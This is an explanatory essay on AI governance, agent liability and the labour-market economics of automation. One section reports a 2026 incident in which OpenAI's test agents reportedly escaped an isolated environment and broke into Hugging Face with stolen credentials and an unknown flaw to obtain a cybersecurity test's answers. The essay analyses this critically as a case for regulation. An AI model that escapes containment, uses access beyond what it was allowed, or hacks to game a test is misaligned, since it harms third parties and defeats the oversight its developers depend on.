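Operators may not know about the harm their systems do to others, and they have little reason to look for it. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose AI impact assessments, modeled on the environmental studies that American agencies carry out before building a highway or an airport. Governments could require these assessments for public projects and for systems with broad effects on society.

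Informal norms can then influence what people build. Employees, customers and shareholders can put pressure on a company, and developers can refuse to work on systems they consider unethical. But this pressure affects a company only through the people in it, so the chapter also calls for laws.

Prohibitions suit uses that are too harmful to allow, and mandates can set minimum safety standards. Taxes are better when society wants to reduce an activity without eliminating it. For instance, tracking people invades their privacy but can also be useful. A tax or fee would reduce tracking, and the revenue could go to the people tracked. The two authors make a similar case for taxing excessive automation.

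New abilities can also create a need for new laws. When surveillance took a lot of labor, governments reserved it for important targets, so a legal limit on mass surveillance would have made little difference. AI removed this practical limit by making surveillance cheap.

Most existing norms apply to the operator, who is supposed to make the AI system comply. Korinek and Balwit argue that this is enough only if the operator follows society's norms and the system does what the operator wants. If either condition fails, they would also place norms directly on the AI system. For example, a lending algorithm might have to meet a fairness standard. Regulators may find the algorithm easier to check than the separate decisions of many loan officers. Such standards could also help a well-meaning but inexperienced developer avoid mistakes.

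### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's complaint against OpenAI describes an attack by about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and said they accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the intrusion involved stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

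The agents failed OpenAI and harmed others at the same time. California's suit, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI itself developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

A company may have too little reason to prevent such accidents even when it does not want them. In an invented example, better isolation costs 5 and reduces the chance of an escape from 10% to 1%. An escape costs the company 20 and other people 100. The company's expected saving from better isolation is 1.8 (9% of 20), so it does not pay for it. The expected saving for society, including the company, is 10.8 (9% of 120), so the isolation is worth its cost. If the company had to pay for the harm to others, its own expected saving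 would rise to 10.8 and it would have reason to buy the isolation.

California's suit may do this only in part. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Court orders to change the company's practices could matter more than the penalties.

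The break-in supports Korinek and Balwit's view that norms on the operator are not enough when the operator cannot control the system. It also shows a limit to placing norms on the system itself. The agents had already bypassed controls meant to isolate them, so they might have ignored a rule against hacking too. In practice, such a norm has to be a standard that developers meet before they run an agent, and people have to check that they comply. The standard also has to cover testing, because rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would not have prevented this attack.

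Impact assessments have a related weakness, since they depend on what the company reveals. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. If so, an assessment based on its public statements would have missed most of them.

### Who is responsible for an AI agent?

California's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeability matters for liability. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent. A person who hires a human agent is also normally liable only for what the agent does within the authority given. The limits of that authority are hard to determine when the instruction is as broad as "go make $1 million". If courts applied these principles unchanged, a developer might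 avoid liability because its agents were unpredictable, and would have less reason to study what they might do.

In their chapter for an NBER handbook, Hadfield and Koh consider two alternatives. One is to register every agent that makes contracts to a person or company legally responsible for everything it does. The other is to make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with assets that a court could seize. Legal personhood could leave victims with little compensation. If an agent holds assets of 10 and does damage of 100, the remaining 90 is still an externality unless someone else must pay. Registration would keep the developer responsible, but it would not always identify an attacker, because an agent using stolen credentials can pass for someone else.

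Hadfield and Koh also discuss licensing agents that work in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, and keeping records of agents' past behavior. Regulators may also need access to AI companies. Regulators can test a finished car, but Hadfield and Koh argue that evaluating an advanced AI model also requires information about its data and training, which companies keep secret. Their chapter raises these as open questions and does not show that any of the institutions would work.

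In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the philosopher Travis LaCroix goes further in making alignment a matter of institutions. LaCroix argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed. A system can fail because its objective is wrong, because people cannot see what it is doing, or because it serves some people and harms others. Each kind of failure needs different institutions. Regulators and liability law can change objectives; audits and incident reports can provide information; and public consultation can give affected people a say. Even a fair procedure for choosing goals would leave the first two problems unsolved.

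The Hugging Face incident seems to have involved problems of both direct and social alignment. The agents apparently pursued success on a test too narrowly, OpenAI failed to stop them in time, and the platform's customers had no say in the risk. Fixing only one of these problems might not have prevented the harm.

LaCroix is more pessimistic than Korinek and Balwit about shared values, arguing that any values common to all humanity would be too abstract to guide an AI system. The break-in suggests an exception, since a rule against breaking into other people's computers is specific and neither side in the California case defends what the agents did. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI took enough precautions, which is closer to LaCroix's question of what is "aligned enough".

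LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, because anyone with a reliable measure could use it to write a better objective. But regulators can deal with a particular failure without a complete measure. For example, they can require companies to report every escape from a test environment and to stop testing if the escapes continue.

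## Automation, displaced workers and the firms that adopted AI

Replacing workers with machines is hard to judge because it is usually lawful and often good for customers. Economists had studied its effects on workers for decades before they turned to AI. Autor (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, an NBER working paper from May, divided their thinking into four stages and found that they had become less optimistic over time.

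The oldest idea was a race between education and technology, in which technology raises the demand for educated workers, and their pay rises relative to everyone else's if schools don't produce enough of them. In the usual version of this theory, technology makes every worker at least as productive as before, so it should not lower anyone's pay. But the real weekly earnings of American men with only a high school diploma fell by 21% between 1979 and 2017, according to the full text of the review in Brookings' *An Inclusive Future?* (2022).

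Economists then began to study the separate tasks that make up a job. Computers took over routine tasks, which a programmer can spell out as rules. This hurt many office and factory workers in the middle of the pay scale, while jobs grew at the top and the bottom. Later research also considered new kinds of work. More than 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Workers as a group can therefore do well if new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones. By one estimate that Autor cites, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1950 to 1987, but automation was faster over the next 30 years.

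AI undermined the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks because it can learn tasks that nobody can write complete rules for. For example, it can learn to recognize a chair from labeled pictures. In his review, Autor found it harder to say what AI could not do than what it could. He nevertheless predicts that people will always be able to earn an income from work, and that AI will be slow to reach low-paid service jobs because robots improve more slowly than software.

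### When lost wages make an economy less efficient

Korinek and Balwit count displaced workers among the people an AI system can harm while serving its operator. But lost wages are a pecuniary externality, which does not by itself make an economy inefficient. Suppose a worker earns 100 for work that a machine can do for 60, and the worker's next best job pays 70. If the firm buys the machine, it saves 40 and the worker loses 30, a net gain of 10. The firm could pay the worker 35 in compensation, and both would be better off than before.

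If the firm pays nothing, a society that cares about the worker may still object to the distribution of the gains. Showing that firms automate more than is efficient requires a further argument, which Beraja and Zorzi provided in June 2022.

In their model, a firm automates one occupation, and wages in that occupation fall. Its workers would earn more elsewhere, but moving takes time. They have to wait for an opening, may spend a while unemployed or retraining, and lose some of the value of their old skills. Their income drops at first and partly recovers later. They would like to borrow against those later earnings but can borrow little or nothing.

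The firm ignores the fact that displaced workers are short of cash. It compares the costs and benefits of automation over time using the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who are not short of cash. The benefits arrive gradually, as workers move to jobs where they are more useful, but displaced workers need money most in the early years, when automation has lowered their wages and they haven't yet moved.

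Slowing automation can help displaced workers who can't borrow. Suppose it would raise a worker's income by $1,000 this year and lower it by $1,000 in five years, with no effect on anyone else. At an interest rate of zero, the two amounts cancel out in the firm's calculation, but a worker struggling to pay the rent is much better off with the money now. If the worker could borrow $1,000 at the same interest rate, slowing automation would not help.

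The argument depends on both obstacles. If workers could change occupations immediately, their losses would be permanent, and they would have no higher future income to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, they could cover the years of low income themselves. Beraja and Zorzi prove that when both obstacles are severe enough, a government can tax automation and influence how workers move between occupations in a way that makes displaced workers better off and others no worse off. The tax is temporary because it is meant to slow automation while workers are still moving.

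### How large is the gain?

In the October 2022 version of their paper, Beraja and Zorzi calculated that slowing automation would improve welfare by the equivalent of a permanent rise in consumption of about 4%. The gain was about 6% if the government also valued redistribution. The policy at least doubled the time automation takes to get halfway to its eventual level (its half-life). In a news article about the research, Olson (2022) reported this as a finding that the speed of automation should be cut in half.

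In the final version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, the gain fell to 0.20%, from the 4% still given in the abstract on the NBER's website. The published model includes income taxes that already cushion some of the workers' losses, which may explain part of the drop. Beraja and Zorzi find in this version that the best policy lengthens the half-life from 16 years to 22. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over ten years and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

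The total effect is small, but the effects on particular groups are larger. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The simulated policy therefore leaves some people worse off, unlike the combination of measures in the theoretical result. The tax may still be cheaper than the alternatives. The government would have to pay displaced workers about $20,000 each on average to give them the same benefit through wage supplements.

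It is also unclear how well the argument fits AI. Beraja and Zorzi think it applies best to technologies such as industrial robots and automated cashiers, which displace people with little savings. AI that processes language tends to affect workers with higher incomes, who can borrow more easily. A government would also find it harder to decide which software to tax than to decide which machines to tax.

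Taxes are another reason to think that firms automate too much. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that the American tax system favors capital over labor. Suppose a worker would do a job for $80, but taxes raise the cost to $100, while an untaxed machine costs $90. The firm buys the machine, even though the worker would have cost society less. They estimate that the best mix of taxes on capital and labor would raise employment by about 4%. This argument applies to well-paid workers too, because it doesn't depend on workers being unable to borrow.

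### If human labor stopped paying for itself

Displaced workers in Beraja and Zorzi's model eventually find better-paid work. Korinek and Juelfs, in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, consider a future in which they might not. They separate three concerns that people often run together:

- **Labor-saving progress.** New technology reduces the demand for labor at given prices, so wages fall even as the economy grows.
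- **Perfect substitutability.** Machines exist that could replace any kind of human labor, whatever they cost.
- **Economic redundancy.** Human work is worth less than it costs to keep a worker alive.

Labor is redundant in the strong sense if machines do every valuable task for less than a worker's cost of living. It is redundant in the weak sense if some jobs still require people, but there are too few of those jobs to keep wages up. As an example of the weak sense, Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs someone to switch on the machines every morning. Human labor is essential there, but most people's work is worth too little to live on.

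They also estimate how quickly machines could go from being able to do everything to doing it cheaply. Let c_m be the cost of replacing a unit of labor in its most expensive use, and c₀ the cost of a worker's subsistence. If the cost of the machines halves every two years, strong redundancy arrives after

2 × log₂(c_m / c₀) years

In the example, the cost falls from $1 billion to $1,000, a factor of a million. That takes about 20 halvings, or 40 years at one halving every two years. The 40 years start only once machines can do every job at some price, so the example is not a forecast for 2062.

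The result depends much more on the speed of the decline than on the starting price. Starting at $500 million would shorten the process by only two years, but if the cost of robots halved every five years instead of every two, the process would take about 100 years. If robots improve more slowly than software, as Autor expects, redundancy would therefore come considerably later, at least for physical work.

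### Who should stop working?

Korinek and Juelfs then ask how much a person should work if the aim is to maximize welfare. The person values consumption above the subsistence level c₀ and also values free time. She would produce w if she worked all the time, and she receives T from other sources, such as investments or government benefits. If T is more than she needs to survive, she should stop working when

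w ≤ v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

The fraction divides the value of the first bit of free time she would give up by the value of a little more consumption. Extra consumption is worth less to her as she gets richer, so a higher income from other sources raises the productivity she needs to make work worthwhile.

If u and v are both logarithmic, the right-hand side becomes T − c₀. Suppose subsistence costs 10 and a person receives 30 without working, so the threshold is 20. Someone who could produce 25 should work a tenth of the time, and someone who could produce 15 should not work at all. If income without work rises to 40, the threshold rises to 30 and the first person should not work either, although her productivity has not changed.

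Low productivity is disastrous for someone without enough other income. A person who needs 10 to survive, receives 5 and can produce only 4 falls short by 1. Whether people could afford to lose their jobs would depend on who received the income from the machines.

For a whole society, the best plan by this standard is to phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce the least and enjoy their jobs the least. Many welfare systems do the opposite by requiring people with low productivity to work. In the version Brookings published in August 2022, Korinek and Juelfs favor an unconditional basic income over benefits that depend on having a job. People could still work for structure or purpose.

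The calculation assumes that society can design its institutions from scratch and share income as it likes. In practice, the owners of the machines would receive the income first and might resist giving it up. An AI system could produce enough for everyone and still not be socially aligned if most people had no claim on what it produced.

### Three objections to redundancy

Korinek and Juelfs respond to the common objection that technology has always created new jobs. They accept that it may continue to do so, since employers can find some use for almost anyone if wages fall far enough, but they worry that those jobs might not pay a living wage. They argue that automation has always left some valuable tasks that only people could do, and that no economic law guarantees this will continue. Their argument shows that workers could become redundant, but it gives no reason to think this is likely.

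A second objection relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose a machine makes 100 chairs or 100 shirts a day, while a person makes one chair or two shirts. The person should make shirts, because the machine's lead is smaller there. But if a shirt sells for 1 and a day's food costs 5, the person earns 2 a day and can't buy enough food. Economists who study trade normally take a country's workers as given and don't consider whether they earn enough to live on.

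Korinek and Juelfs's reply depends on machines becoming steadily cheaper. If chips or electricity ran short, owners would save their machines for the most valuable work, and people could earn more doing the rest. Comparative advantage could then keep wages above subsistence for a long time.

The third objection is that people will always want some services from other people. Korinek and Juelfs call the jobs that provide these services "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. For these jobs to survive, customers must be able to tell humans from machines, prefer the humans even when the machines do better work, and have enough money to pay them. The money need not come from wages, so wealthy owners of machines could employ many people this way. Korinek and Juelfs accept that enough nostalgic jobs would prevent redundancy, but nobody knows how many there would be.

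### What firms had adopted

*Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, November 2022) uses a survey that the US Census Bureau sent to more than 300,000 American firms in 2019. The bureau asked whether the firms had used five technologies between 2016 and 2018, why they had adopted them and how their workforces had changed.

| Technology | Firms using it | Workers employed by those firms |
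|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| Robotics | 2% | 15.7% |
| Dedicated equipment | 19.6% | 36.4% |
| Specialized software | 40.2% | 64.4% |
| Cloud computing | 34% | 61.8% |

The second column counts everyone at a firm that used the technology, including people whose work did not involve it. It is much higher because large firms were more likely to adopt. Half of all firms used none of the five technologies. Firms that did not adopt mostly said the technologies did not apply to their business or cost too much.

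Firms that employed 55% of the workers at companies using AI said they had adopted it to automate tasks that people had been doing, though Gans and the other Toronto economists preferred to think of AI as cheaper prediction.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that use of the five technologies was associated with 11.4% higher labor productivity. This figure is not specific to AI, and it does not show that the technologies raised productivity. If firms that were already more productive were more likely to adopt the technologies, a survey would find a difference even if the technologies had no effect. Comparing firms of similar size and age in the same industry reduces this problem, but better-run firms may still be quicker to adopt.

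Between 30% and 40% of adopters, depending on the technology, said it had increased their need for skills, and almost none said it had reduced that need. Most reported no change in their number of workers, and the rest were split between increases and decreases. The survey cannot show whether automation reduced employment overall, because these answers leave out workers at other companies. An adopter may keep all its staff but take customers from a rival, which then has to lay people off, much as adopters hurt their rivals in Gans's competitive model.

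### Adoption and jobs in 2026

AI is now far more common in business. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used it. Comparing this with the earlier 3.2% exaggerates the growth, because the surveys differed in their questions and respondents. A Census Bureau survey found that 18% of American firms used AI in December 2025.

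More than 90% of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. About two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). If so, Beraja and Zorzi's tax would not help many of the people affected, because its benefits go to workers already in automated occupations. American employees, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%, though neither forecast includes jobs at companies that do not exist yet.

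Some workers can lose out even when the average effect is close to zero. Yotzov and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and coauthors, who used American payroll records to estimate that AI had reduced the relative employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 16%. But Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024.

Korinek and Juelfs wrote in 2022 that AI was "clearly nowhere near" being able to perform all human work. That no longer describes computer work well, since current systems can write programs and carry out long tasks on their own. Even earlier systems changed the demand for some of this work. Teutloff and coauthors estimated that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.
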